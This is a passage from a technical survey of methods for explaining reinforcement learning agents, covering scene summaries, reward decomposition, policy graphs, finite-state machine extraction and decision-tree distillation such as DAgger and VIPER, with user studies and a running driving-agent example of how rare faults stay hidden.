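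The drawback is that we have to know how the viewer reasons. Lage and colleagues used simulated viewers to measure how much a wrong guess about this reasoning reduces prediction accuracy. The table gives the share of unseen states in which these viewers predicted the right action from the summaries that the researchers later showed to people. The two environments are a grid of colored squares and a simulator of HIV treatment.

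| Scenes chosen for | Viewer | Grid | HIV treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating viewer | Imitating | 63% | 89% |
| Imitating viewer | Inferring goals | 20% | 44% |
| Goal-inferring viewer | Inferring goals | 91% | 91% |
| Goal-inferring viewer | Imitating | 24% | 76% |

Random guessing among the grid's five possible moves would be right 20% of the time, so scenes chosen for the wrong viewer were nearly useless there. The researchers picked these summaries because they showed the effect clearly, but a companion paper, *Toward Robust Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019), found a similar pattern. Some summaries worked reasonably well for both kinds of viewer in the HIV simulator and a small Pac-Man game, but none did in the grid.

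Real people were harder to classify. Lage and colleagues showed summaries to 147 people and asked each to predict nine further actions. In the HIV simulator, 78% described something like imitation and only one person described inferring goals. People were right 45% of the time with scenes chosen for imitation and 33% with scenes chosen for inferring goals, while guessing would be right 25% of the time.

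In the grid, 27% of people seemed to infer goals and 15% to imitate, while the others' descriptions were too vague to tell. The choice of scenes made no difference here (38% and 37% correct), but the way people reasoned did. Those who reported inferring goals were right 66% of the time, and those who reported imitating were right 27% of the time. Some people also thought the agent was heading for the center of the screen, although they had been told that it navigated only by the color of the squares.

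### Scenes where two agents disagree

People often have to choose between two agents, or between two versions of one agent. Separate summaries can be a poor basis for this choice because the same states tend to be important for good agents, which tend to act correctly in them. The summaries may then look alike even if the agents behave very differently in other states.

Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, look directly for differences between two agents. Their algorithm runs one agent, the leader, and checks which action the other would choose in each state. When the two choose different actions, the second agent acts on its own for a few steps, and the algorithm records the result. The algorithm then returns to the state where they disagreed and continues with the leader. Because the leader determines which states come up, the algorithm repeats the process with the roles reversed.

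Many disagreements don't matter. Two cars may pass a truck on different sides and end up in the same place. The algorithm therefore ranks disagreements by how different the outcomes are:

$$\bigl|V(s_1) - V(s_2)\bigr|$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the states the two agents reach after the same number of steps, and $V$ is the sum of the two agents' estimates of how good a state is, each first converted to a common scale.

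In one study, 74 people compared three agents that play Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. The agents' average scores were 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. For all three pairs, people identified the better agent significantly more often when shown the agents' disagreements than when shown HIGHLIGHTS summaries. With HIGHLIGHTS, many misjudged the best agent, probably because of one scene in which it hopped between logs and looked indecisive.

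A second study, with 45 people, asked which of two highway drivers showed more of a trait, such as keeping its distance. Disagreements summaries worked significantly better than HIGHLIGHTS summaries for one pair of drivers, mainly because one HIGHLIGHTS summary happened to show a driver only in the bottom lane. For the other pair there was no clear advantage, and people had no clear preference between the methods. The evidence that Disagreements summaries help is therefore stronger for picking the better agent than for describing how two agents differ.

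Disagreements can also reveal dangers that one agent doesn't recognize, if the other agent does. If we compare our driving agent with one that stays in its lane in fog, they disagree in every foggy state without a slow car or a free left lane. The second agent's estimates count for half of $V$, so if it has learned that driving into an occupied lane is disastrous, these scenes will rank highly. But if both agents make the same mistake, they don't disagree and the summary won't show it.

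Like HIGHLIGHTS, the method needs a list of separate actions to compare. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) instead measures how far two agents' behavior diverges, which would also suit robots with continuous controls such as a steering angle.

### Scenes the user asks for

Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025), in *ASQ-IT*, let people request scenes themselves. Users choose from menus how a clip should begin and end, and what should stay the same or change in between. For example, they can ask for clips in which a car starts in lane 1 behind another car and remains behind a car until it reaches lane 4. The program translates the request into a formula in temporal logic:

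$$(\varphi_s \wedge \varphi_c) \wedge X(\varphi_c \; U \; \varphi_e)$$

The starting condition $\varphi_s$ and the constraint $\varphi_c$ must hold in the first state. From the next state on ($X$), the constraint must hold until ($U$) the ending condition $\varphi_e$ does. The program then searches a library of recorded runs, reading forward to find where a match ends and backward to find where it begins. This search took about a fifth of a second on average.

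Forty people without training in logic tried the menus and then matched requests to clips and descriptions. On four of the six questions, about 90% chose the right answer from four options. Most errors came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from ignoring the constraint.

In a second study, 13 graduate students had to debug a car by finding what made it try to crash. The researchers had built it to drive normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen. Four of the eight students who could request scenes identified this trigger exactly, compared with one of the five who watched up to forty HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips.

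With so few people, the difference in success could easily be chance, but the way they worked is informative. After watching two example clips, four of the five students with HIGHLIGHTS had the right trigger among their guesses, compared with two of the eight with ASQ-IT. Three of those four then replaced it with a vaguer answer. They couldn't request scenes to test their guesses, and the clips often showed the moments before a crash without the trigger. Students with ASQ-IT could test each guess by requesting the relevant situation, and six of the eight revised their original guesses.

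Requests don't depend on the agent's Q-values, so a user who suspects a problem with fog can ask for foggy scenes. This works only if someone thinks of fog, the designers include it in the menus, and the library contains it. The wording of the request also matters. One student asked for clips that ended in a particular lane, hoping to see the agent fail to get there, but the program returns only clips in which the agent succeeds. To see how the driving agent handles fog, we should specify fog at the start of the clip and leave the ending open.

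Amitai and colleagues suggest starting with HIGHLIGHTS for an overview and then using requests to investigate specific behavior. They acknowledge that requests may be unnecessary work for someone who wants only a general impression.

### Adding explanations to the scenes

All of these methods show what the agent does without showing why. Researchers have therefore combined scenes with explanations of the decisions in them.

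Huber and colleagues added saliency maps. They trained three Pac-Man agents: one with the normal rewards, one rewarded only for eating power pills, and one with an extra penalty for being caught by ghosts. They divided 133 people into four groups. Two groups saw scenes chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and two saw random scenes from ordinary play. One group of each kind also saw saliency maps over the video. Participants described each agent's strategy, chose up to three objects they thought mattered most to it, and judged which agent in each pair played better.

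The choice of scenes had a strong effect. People who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV scenes did better at describing the agents and at choosing between them. The saliency maps helped people recognize some aspects of the agents' strategies, but in most cases they didn't significantly improve the results.

The maps themselves may be part of the problem. Huber and colleagues tested them by randomizing the network's learned weights one layer at a time. The maps changed, but they weren't sensitive enough to the final layers, which turn what the network has detected into a Q-value for each action. So the maps couldn't properly distinguish the reasons for one action from those for another.

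Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, replaced the maps with reward decomposition. The network learns a separate Q-value for each component $c$ of the reward, such as speed or safety, and the agent chooses the action with the highest total:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

Suppose our driving agent is behind a slow car in clear weather with the left lane free. If it changes lane, it expects 12 from speed and −2 from safety, a total of 10. If it stays, it expects 4 from speed and 0 from safety, a total of 4. A bar chart of these numbers shows that the agent changes lane to gain speed and accepts a small risk. Unlike a saliency map, the chart comes from the numbers the agent uses to decide, but the agent has to learn the speed and safety values separately from the start.

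The researchers again compared four groups, with or without HIGHLIGHTS and with or without reward bars. After screening, 127 people remained in a highway study and 159 in a Pac-Man study. Participants compared pairs of reward components, such as driving fast and staying in the right-hand lane, and said which one the agent valued more.

Reward bars improved the answers in both studies. Without bars, HIGHLIGHTS scenes led to better answers than random scenes only in Pac-Man, and adding HIGHLIGHTS to the bars made no significant difference overall. Combining HIGHLIGHTS with bars seemed to help when an agent's preferences were close. For an agent that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lane, the average share of correct answers was 55% with HIGHLIGHTS and bars, 44% with random scenes and bars, 26% with HIGHLIGHTS alone and 18% with random scenes alone.

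People with bars saw still images while the others saw videos, so the bars were not the only difference between the groups. The task also favored the bars, because participants answered questions about the same reward components that the bars displayed. That may be why the bars worked so well here, while a summary of expected rewards helped little in the study by Towers and colleagues.

Reward bars can't correct the agent's mistaken expectations either. In the foggy state with a car in the left lane, the agent might expect a reward of 6 for speed and −1 for safety if it changes lane. The bars would accurately show why it moves left, but they would also make the move look almost risk-free.

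## Grouping states into a graph of the policy

Selected scenes show separate moments, but not how the agent gets from one to the next. A *policy graph* merges similar states into nodes and connects them with arrows that give the probability of each move. People can use it to follow the likely course of an episode, look for loops and see which situations lead to failure. Saulières counts 34 surrogates, nine of which are graphs.

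### Abstract policy graphs

Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, build a graph from recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. The method is for policies that always take the same action in a given state. It uses yes-or-no features and the agent's own estimate of the return from each state:

1. Discard any transition whose action the current policy would not take, since many records come from earlier in training.
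2. Group the remaining transitions by action.
3. In each group, calculate the importance of every feature.
4. Find the highest importance in any group, and split that group in two by that feature.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no importance is above a threshold $\varepsilon$.

The importance of feature $f$ in a group is

$$I_f = |q_1 - q_0|\,\sqrt{p_0\,p_1}$$

where $p_1$ is the share of the group's states that have the feature and $q_1$ is the average expected return in those states. $p_0$ and $q_0$ are the same quantities for states without the feature. The idea is that the agent probably treats states alike if it takes the same action in them and expects similar returns.

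Each final group becomes a node. The probability on an arrow from node A to node B is the share of A's transitions that end in B, so if 30 of A's 200 transitions end in B, the arrow shows 15%.

The computation grows linearly with the number of transitions and, at worst, quadratically with the number of features. Each split fixes one feature within a group, so with $F$ features a transition can go through at most $F$ rounds of splitting, and each round checks all $F$ features.

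Topin and Veloso tested the method on a simulated factory of their own design, where the agent makes items from other items. One graph had a node for all states where items 2 and 3 were in stock, and in those states the agent made item 1, which matched the recipe for item 1. With 15 items, there are 32,768 possible states. The method correctly identified whether a feature mattered in a state over 93% of the time, given transitions from only 10% of the states where the task was unfinished. The graphs also stayed small, with the number of nodes growing more slowly than the number of items as the number of states rose from 32 to about a billion.

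The method can still hide a rare condition. For the driving agent, the "change lane" group contains the 24.75% of visited states with clear weather, a slow car and a free lane, plus the 1% with fog. Suppose the agent expects a return of 10 in the clear states and 5 in the foggy ones. Fog makes up 3.9% of the group, so its importance is $5\sqrt{0.039 \times 0.961}$, or 0.97. Topin and Veloso set $\varepsilon$ to the smallest gap between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions, which was 1 in the earlier example. The importance of fog is below $\varepsilon$, so the method does not split the group. The graph then shows a lane change that ends in a crash about 2% of the time, although the rate is zero in clear weather and 50% in fog.

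### How merging misleads

In the factory, the graphs predicted the agent's later actions reliably when actions had deterministic outcomes. When outcomes were partly random, accuracy fell steadily for predictions further ahead. The graph assumes that the next node depends only on the current one, which may be false if a node mixes different kinds of state.

Suppose a node joins "quick" states, which the agent leaves with probability 0.9 per step, and "slow" states, which it leaves with probability 0.1. Both are equally common among recorded visits, and a quick state never turns into a slow one, or the reverse, while the agent remains in the node. The graph shows a 50% chance of leaving. It therefore predicts that the agent will still be there after two steps with probability $0.5^2$, or 25%. The true figure is

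$$\frac{0.1^2 + 0.9^2}{2} = 41\%$$

because most of the agents that remain after one step are in slow states. The error grows with time.

| Steps later | Still in the node, according to the graph | Actually still in the node |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% |
| 5 | 3% | 30% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17% |

The one-step prediction is exactly right, so checking it would not reveal the problem. A better test is whether knowing the previous node improves prediction of the next one. For each visit to a node, we record the previous node, which may be the same as the current one, and the next node. We then predict the next node twice, once from the current node alone and once from the current and previous nodes together, using episodes not used to build the graph.

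In this example, a stay in quick states lasts 1.11 steps on average and a stay in slow states lasts 10. The agent must therefore enter quick states nine times as often as slow ones for both to be equally common among visits. As a result, an agent that has just arrived leaves on the next step 82% of the time, while one that was already in the node leaves 18% of the time. If we know the previous node, we can predict whether the agent will leave with 82% accuracy instead of 50%, so we should split the node.

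The test needs a lot of data, because a graph with 20 nodes has up to 400 combinations of previous and current node. It also misses mixtures that can't be detected from the path. If fog comes and goes at random from one step to the next, the previous node gives no information about it, so the "change lane" node passes the test.

### Nodes with labels in words

*CAPS* (McCalmon, Le and colleagues, 2022) forms nodes by clustering recorded data, then describes each node in words. The data cover at most 500 steps and include the state, the agent's action and its expected return. CAPS trains a decision tree to distinguish these data from artificial points scattered evenly over the same space. The tree's leaves mark regions where the recorded data are dense, and these regions become the clusters.

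Cutting the tree at a lower height gives fewer, broader clusters. CAPS chooses the height that minimizes

$$\text{value error} + \text{average action entropy} + \alpha \times \text{number of clusters}$$

The value error measures how badly the graph's transitions reproduce the agent's expected returns. The entropy is high when the agent takes many different actions within a cluster, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for a large graph.

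To label the nodes, users supply simple descriptions such as "moving left slowly", each with a rule for checking whether it holds. A node's label includes a description if it holds in more than a chosen share of the node's states. An older method required it to hold in all of them and often produced no label. But the looser threshold can leave out exceptions, such as the fog in 3.9% of the states in the driving agent's "change lane" node.

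McCalmon and colleagues tested the graphs on Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. People saw a picture of the car, chose the matching node, learned which node was correct, and then predicted the agent's action.

| Explanation | People | Correct node | Correct action | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |
| Older graph with pictures | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
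| Abstract policy graph | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| No graph | 33 | – | 3% | – |

The paper's abstract gives 80% for CAPS and 10% for the next best graph, but those figures cover only the 20 people in each group who took longest to answer. The difference is also large when everyone is counted. However, the abstract policy graph had no labels in words or pictures, so people could hardly match a picture to one of its nodes. This makes the study better evidence for labels than for this way of clustering. The 3% without a graph is far below the 33% expected from guessing among three actions, probably because people expected the car to drive straight at the hill.

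McCalmon and colleagues also measured fidelity over about 2,000 steps in five simple environments. CAPS matched or beat both older graphs in all but one, a small grid world where the abstract policy graph could nearly memorize the right action for each state.

Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023), in *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*, added each node's probability of failure and expected time to the goal. Students could also ask what would happen if the agent started somewhere else. Afterwards, 21 of 44 students were more confident that they understood the Mountain Car agent, and 8 were less confident. The study had no comparison group, so the new information may not have caused the change.

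### Extracting a machine from a network with memory

Some agents use a recurrent network, which carries a list of numbers from step to step as a memory. The same screen can then lead to different actions, so the nodes have to represent the memory too.

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, turn a recurrent policy network into a *Moore machine*, which consists of a finite set of memory states, each labeled with an action, and a table that gives the next memory state for each current state and observation. They train two small networks to compress the memory and the observation into codes of −1, 0 and 1 and to reconstruct the originals. They insert these networks into the agent, retrain it briefly if it plays worse, and record which codes follow which. Finally, a standard algorithm merges states and observations to produce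 the smallest equivalent machine.

The method worked well on artificial tasks with known answers. On Atari games, it produced surprisingly small machines. For Pong, it reduced 373 memory states and 372 observations to 3 states and 10 observations, and the machine still scored the maximum of 21. The next state depended only on the observation, so Koul and colleagues concluded that the Pong policy needed no memory. The machines for Bowling and Freeway had only one observation, so what was on the screen did not affect those policies' actions.

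Rare situations caused trouble here as well. The original Breakout agent scored 773, but the best machine scored 423. A player has to press the fire button to continue after clearing the first wall of bricks, and the machine never did.

### What the smallest machine hid

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) found in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* that the smallest machines were hard to interpret. The minimization algorithm preserves a machine's actions but does not account for what its states mean. In Pong, the agent's course depended on the screen at only one point, and the algorithm had merged that point with unrelated states from fixed sequences of moves.

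They recovered this *decision point* by starting from the full machine and making only simple reductions, such as replacing each unbranched chain of states with a single arrow. Several hundred states shrank to one decision point, which the agent reached once per round and left by one of three loops.

To see what determined the choice, they compared screens that led to different loops. The screens were almost identical, but the ball starts in a very slightly different position in odd and even rounds, and the agent was responding to that difference. An attribution map highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles, which looks like sensible play.

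They then tested whether the choice of branch mattered. *Functional pruning* removes one branch at a time, starting with the least used, and the agent takes the most common branch instead. If the score doesn't drop, the branch stays removed. In Pong, a single fixed loop still scored 21. In all seven Atari games they studied, every agent could play just as well from a fixed sequence of actions, without looking at the screen. This included one Space Invaders agent whose machine originally had 102 decision points.

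This changes the earlier reading of Pong. The small machine suggested a player that reacts to the screen and needs no memory, but the larger one could work from memory alone. Both can reproduce the same play because the games were deterministic. The same actions always led to the same screens, so an observation could simply mark the time.

Pruning changes the policy, however, so it shows which observations the agent needs for its score but not which ones the original policy uses. The original Pong agent, for example, responded to the ball's starting position. The finding also depends on the games being predictable. In a landing simulation with random variation, pruning removed only 11 of 195 decision points from one machine and 19 of 249 from another. In Atari games with added randomness, different episodes produced mostly separate sets of states, and the graphs were too large to analyze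 easily.

### Discovering behaviors

Newer methods group stretches of behavior instead of single states. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) links parts of trajectories by how often one follows another and how close together they are, then looks for clusters. The clusters included crossing lava, exploring near a wall and approaching the goal in a grid world, and slow walking, fast running and movements that led to instability for a simulated running robot. The clusters match behaviors that people recognize but, as with the attribution maps for Pong, this match doesn't show what the agent's next move depends on.

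*Behavior Graphs* (2026) applies a similar idea to robots. It averages the policy network's internal representation over short periods, clusters the averages, and merges all runs into one graph that leads from a start node to success or failure. The paper also considers a tree with a separate branch for each sequence of behaviors. This would avoid the merging error by preserving the path into every node, but the tree grows with every new ordering of the same behaviors.

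### Causal graphs

The arrows in a policy graph show which states follow others. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) builds causal graphs, whose arrows show which features affect others, for agents in a strategy game. The features include the number of barracks or soldiers on each side. For each pair of features, the method fits a model that predicts the change in one from the other while accounting for the rest. It draws an arrow if at least 97.5% of the estimated effects have the same sign. A global graph covers all recorded play, and a local version gives the strength of each effect in one situation.

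They tested how well the local models predicted actions in four environments, compared with a decision tree trained directly on the state features.

| Environment | Causal model | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 91.4% | 94.1% |
| LunarLander | 88.7% | 85.1% |
| PongDuel | 90.2% | 88.3% |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 86.0% | 80.3% |

These figures cover only states where the causal model had an arrow pointing to the action. In a study with eight experienced players, the players got all eight predictions of what would happen next right with the local graphs, and four of eight right with SHAP values. Zhang and colleagues describe the study as exploratory.

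Some arrows may reflect the rules of the game rather than the agent's policy. For example, one runs from barracks to light soldiers, which barracks produce whatever the policy. The method also infers causes from recorded play, assuming that the features include everything relevant. If they leave out something that affects both ends of an arrow, the arrow may be spurious. Zhang and colleagues present the graphs as models of the agent's behavior, not of its internal reasoning.

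In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) add a small random shift to each action as the agent runs and record the effect on its total reward. From these runs they learn a graph with two nodes, the reward and a cause that summarizes the states and actions that most affect it. The summary is good if changing an action in the full system has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the small graph. They prove that for a certain class of systems, if a perfect summary exists, it is unique apart from its scale and starting point.

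In simulated pendulum control and robot table tennis, the method revealed biases and ways the policies failed. It explains what makes a policy succeed or fail, so it doesn't replace a graph that predicts the agent's next move. Because it shifts only the actions, it explores situations close to those the agent already visits.

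## Distilling a policy into a decision tree

A decision tree gives a definite action for every state, whereas a policy graph shows how one kind of situation leads to another. The tree consists of yes-or-no questions about the state's features, and each series of answers ends in a leaf that specifies an action. People can trace the path behind any decision, and a computer can run the tree in place of the agent. Researchers obtain such trees by *distillation*, which means training a simple model on the policy's decisions.

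### Fitting a tree to recorded decisions

The simplest approach is to run the policy, record each state and action, and fit a tree to the records. The standard algorithm, CART, works from the top down. At each node, it measures how mixed the recorded actions are, using the Gini impurity

$$1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

where $p_k$ is the share of states in which the policy took action $k$. It picks the question that lowers the average impurity most, then repeats the process in each branch.

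For the driving agent, the impurity starts at 0.382. Asking about a slow car lowers it to 0.260, and asking about the left lane does equally well. Asking about fog lowers it only to 0.371, because fog is so rare. A small tree therefore asks about the slow car and then the lane:

- No slow car: stay.
- Slow car, left lane occupied: stay.
- Slow car, left lane free: change lane.

This tree gives the same account as the first section and matches the policy in 99.25% of visited states. To match the policy everywhere, it needs a question about fog under each "stay" leaf, for a total of five leaves. A tree that started with the fog question would need only four, but CART doesn't find it because it chooses each question without considering the ones that could follow.

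How many journeys contain a disagreement between the tree and the policy depends on how the disagreements are spread, as well as on the fidelity. At a fidelity of 99.25%, if a journey has 100 independent steps, the two disagree at least once with probability $1 - 0.9925^{100}$, or 53%. If fog instead lasts for whole journeys and affects 1% of them, all the disagreements fall in that 1%.

### Asking the policy again

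Recorded decisions also cover only the states the policy reached. One wrong action by the tree can lead to a state the policy would have avoided. The records contain nothing like that state, so the tree may keep making mistakes.

Suppose the tree errs in a share $\varepsilon$ of the policy's states, and an episode has $T$ steps. The first mistake has a probability of about $\varepsilon$ at each step, and it can make all the remaining steps wrong, which is half the episode on average. The expected number of wrong steps can therefore reach about $T^2\varepsilon/2$ when $T\varepsilon$ is small. With an error rate of 0.75% and 100 steps, the tree averages 0.75 mistakes per episode if they don't affect later actions, and 30 if the first one makes every later action wrong.

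Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the general limit. If each step costs between 0 and 1, and $J$ is the expected total cost of an episode, then an imitator $\hat\pi$ of the policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi) + T^2\varepsilon$$

and in some tasks the loss really does grow with the square of the episode length. They proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

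1. Run the policy, record its decisions, and fit a first imitator.
2. Run the imitator and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the policy what it would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier records and fit a new imitator.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the imitator that performs best in validation.

The records now include the results of the imitator's own mistakes, along with the policy's way of recovering from them. If $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the states the imitator itself visits, the limit becomes

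$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi) + uT\varepsilon$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the original policy takes over immediately after. If the policy can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the loss grows only in proportion to $T$. But $u$ can be as large as $T$ when one wrong action can ruin the rest of the episode, and the new limit is then no better than the old one.

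Ross and colleagues tested DAgger with simple linear models instead of trees. In a kart-racing game, a model that learned only from a human's laps didn't improve with more laps, because the laps were all alike and included no recoveries from errors. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the model no longer fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the teacher always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so a model trained only on the teacher's play often got stuck right in front of them. Models trained with DAgger also got stuck at first, but they learned to get out from the actions the teacher chose for those positions.

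DAgger only works if the policy can still be queried. In *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025) consider this its main drawback and instead train an imitator on a fixed set of recordings. Another way to get varied recordings, described in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), is to add random noise to the expert's actions so that the system comes close to failure. These recordings show how the expert recovers from random disturbances, but the tree's own errors may lead to situations the recordings don't cover.

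Neither method helps much with fog. The tree's actions don't affect the weather, so fog makes up 1% of the records whether the tree or the policy is driving.

### VIPER

DAgger treats every disagreement as equally bad. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which concentrates on the states where a disagreement could cost the most. Let $V(s)$ be the return the policy expects from state $s$. The loss from the tree's choice there is

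$$\ell(s,\hat\pi) = V(s) - Q(s,\hat\pi(s))$$

where $Q$ gives the policy's Q-values. The average of this loss over the states the tree visits, multiplied by $T$, is exactly the return that the tree loses compared with the policy.

This loss is hard to minimize directly, so Bastani and colleagues replace it with an upper limit. If the tree agrees with the policy in a state, the loss is zero. If it disagrees, they assume the worst and charge

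$$\tilde\ell(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

VIPER runs DAgger with one extra step. Before fitting each tree, it draws a new training set from the accumulated records, picking each state with probability proportional to $\tilde\ell(s)$. CART can then run unmodified, because states with a higher $\tilde\ell(s)$ appear more often. When a network provides action probabilities but no Q-values, VIPER uses each action's log probability instead.

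For imitators with a suitable (convex) loss, Bastani and colleagues prove that after enough rounds, with high probability, at least one of them satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi) + T\varepsilon_N + \tilde O(1)$$

Here $J$ is minus the return, $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest average weighted loss that any imitator of the chosen kind achieves on the states collected over $N$ rounds, and the last term grows at most very slowly. The factor $u$ is gone because the weights now account for how much return each mistake loses. The guarantee doesn't cover trees, however, because their loss isn't convex and no known training algorithm for them meets the theorem's conditions. VIPER is therefore a heuristic motivated by the theory.

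It worked well in the original experiments.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's return | Network's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong against a wall | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

Plain DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for a perfect score in Atari Pong, about ten times as many as VIPER. For a score of 20, DAgger needed 3,459 nodes and VIPER needed 127.

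The Pong result also shows how the choice of features limits what a tree can reveal. The network played from images, but the tree received only the position and motion of the ball and of the player's own paddle. Other Pong networks discussed earlier relied on the opponent's paddle. If this one did too, the tree could not show it.

### What VIPER leaves out

When the policy picks the action with the highest Q-value, $\tilde\ell(s)$ equals the state importance that HIGHLIGHTS uses to choose scenes. VIPER therefore neglects the same states as HIGHLIGHTS, namely those that the agent's Q-values wrongly mark as harmless.

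In the earlier example of three states with a slow car ahead, the foggy one had an importance of 1, compared with 6 and 94 for the two in clear weather. About 50 in 10,000 ordinary records of these states show the foggy one, and VIPER's resampling reduces that to about one in 10,000.

Correct Q-values wouldn't solve the problem. In the foggy state, the policy moves into an occupied lane, which is the worst available action. With correct Q-values, $V(s)$ would equal the lowest Q-value, so the state's weight would be zero. VIPER is designed to find a tree that loses no return, and a tree can't lose return by failing to copy the worst action. HIGHLIGHTS would do better, because with correct Q-values the state's importance would be 94.

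The three-leaf tree stays in its lane in fog and the agent does not, so the tree drives better than the agent but is a misleading description of how the agent behaves.

### When fidelity and return disagree

Bastani and colleagues give an example in which fidelity and return diverge sharply. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor. The largest reward is behind a side exit near the left end, and a slightly smaller one is at the right end. The policy goes left and takes the exit. An imitator that always goes left agrees with the policy at every step but one, yet it misses the exit and earns nothing, while one that always goes right disagrees at almost every step and earns nearly the full reward.

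Qian, Guo and Zhao (*ReShap*, 2026) saw a similar reversal when they distilled a network that controls a simulated lunar lander. A tree agreed with the network in 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% of the network's return. A logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the features for each action, agreed in 73.0% of states and earned 198.4% of the network's return. Qian and colleagues therefore treat return as the main measure and fidelity as secondary.

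That is sensible when choosing a controller. Fidelity matters more when describing the network, and a model that earns twice the network's return clearly behaves differently. High fidelity can also be uninformative. One of the Atari networks took the same action in every recorded state, so every surrogate matched it perfectly.

### How large the trees get

Trees for harder tasks can be far too large to read. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) distilled networks that control a team of simulated drones. The drones move on a 20-by-20 grid, send each other messages and try to capture three targets within 200 steps. For a team of five, trees with at most 10 questions on any path matched the networks in 91.2% of held-out states. Raising the limit to 15 increased fidelity to 97.9%, but each drone's tree then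 had about 1,800 internal nodes. Raising it to 20 increased fidelity only to 98.3%, with about 4,200 internal nodes per tree.

Even at 97.9% agreement, each tree disagrees with its network about four times in an episode of 200 steps. Farooq and Iqbal present the full trees for a computer to check. For human readers, they suggest extracting the 8 to 15 nodes on the paths that lead to likely collisions.

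Better features can improve fidelity more than extra nodes can. With only the 14 raw inputs, trees of depth 15 had a fidelity of 78.2%. The rest of the improvement came from hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of drones within range. Ordinary trees test one feature at a time, so they may need a long series of splits to represent a condition that depends on two features together. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* avoids this for a control task by adding a feature that combines the current error with its rate of change, which keeps the tree to a depth of 7.

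The features also have to mean something to the reader. Qian and colleagues distilled Atari networks into trees using 16 numbers that a neural network had extracted from the screen. The first test in one of their trees for Ms. Pac-Man is whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. Anyone can follow that rule without learning anything about the game.

### Pruning a large tree

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, start with trees of up to 1,024 leaves and prune them. Their most successful method runs the tree, counts how often it visits each node and removes a batch of the least visited ones. It then runs the smaller tree and accepts the change if the return hasn't fallen too far, either since the previous step or overall. Otherwise, it splits the batch in half and tries each half separately. It also merges neighboring leaves that give the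 same action.

On a pole-balancing task, this reduced the tree to six leaves without lowering performance. The table shows selected steps for a lunar lander whose network averaged a return of about 262.

| Leaves | Average return | Share of the network's return |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 89.8% |
| 654 | 219.0 | 83.2% |
| 126 | 163.5 | 62.1% |
| 116 | 137.9 | 52.4% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 78.4% |
| 29 | 185.3 | 70.4% |

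The tree with 32 leaves did better than the one with 126. Ringer and Tokic suggest that pruning can remove branches that fit noise in the training data. The difference may also be partly due to chance, since the returns in the table have standard deviations of 91 to 164.

Pruning can't restore behavior that the original tree failed to capture. On two simulated robots, the unpruned trees already had much lower returns than their networks, at 5,023 against 8,898 for the half-cheetah and 1,815 against 3,917 for a walking robot. Ringer and Tokic attribute this to the limit of 1,024 leaves. They also point out that leaf count measures readability only indirectly, because a larger tree with clear features may be easier to understand than a small one with obscure features.

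Pruning by visits and return is risky if the aim is to find faults, because it keeps a rarely visited leaf only if removing that leaf would lower the return. In the five-leaf tree for the driving agent, the two foggy leaves account for 0.5% and 0.25% of visits, so the method would try to remove them first. The return would probably rise, because the car would no longer move into occupied lanes in fog. The method would then accept the change and delete the only sign of the agent's worst fault.

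### Regions with a formula in each

Trees are awkward for continuous actions, such as how hard to accelerate, because an ordinary leaf gives one fixed value. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) divides the states into regions and fits a linear formula in each. Each state belongs to the region with the nearest center.

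The method starts with one region. It fits the formula to the policy's recorded actions, then looks for states that are far from the center and where the policy's Q-function gives the formula's action a low value. It clusters these states, makes each cluster's center the center of a new region, and refits all the formulas. It repeats this for a set number of rounds. The table compares the results with a version that places new centers at random.

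| Task | Network's return | Return with Q-values | Regions | Return with random centers | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
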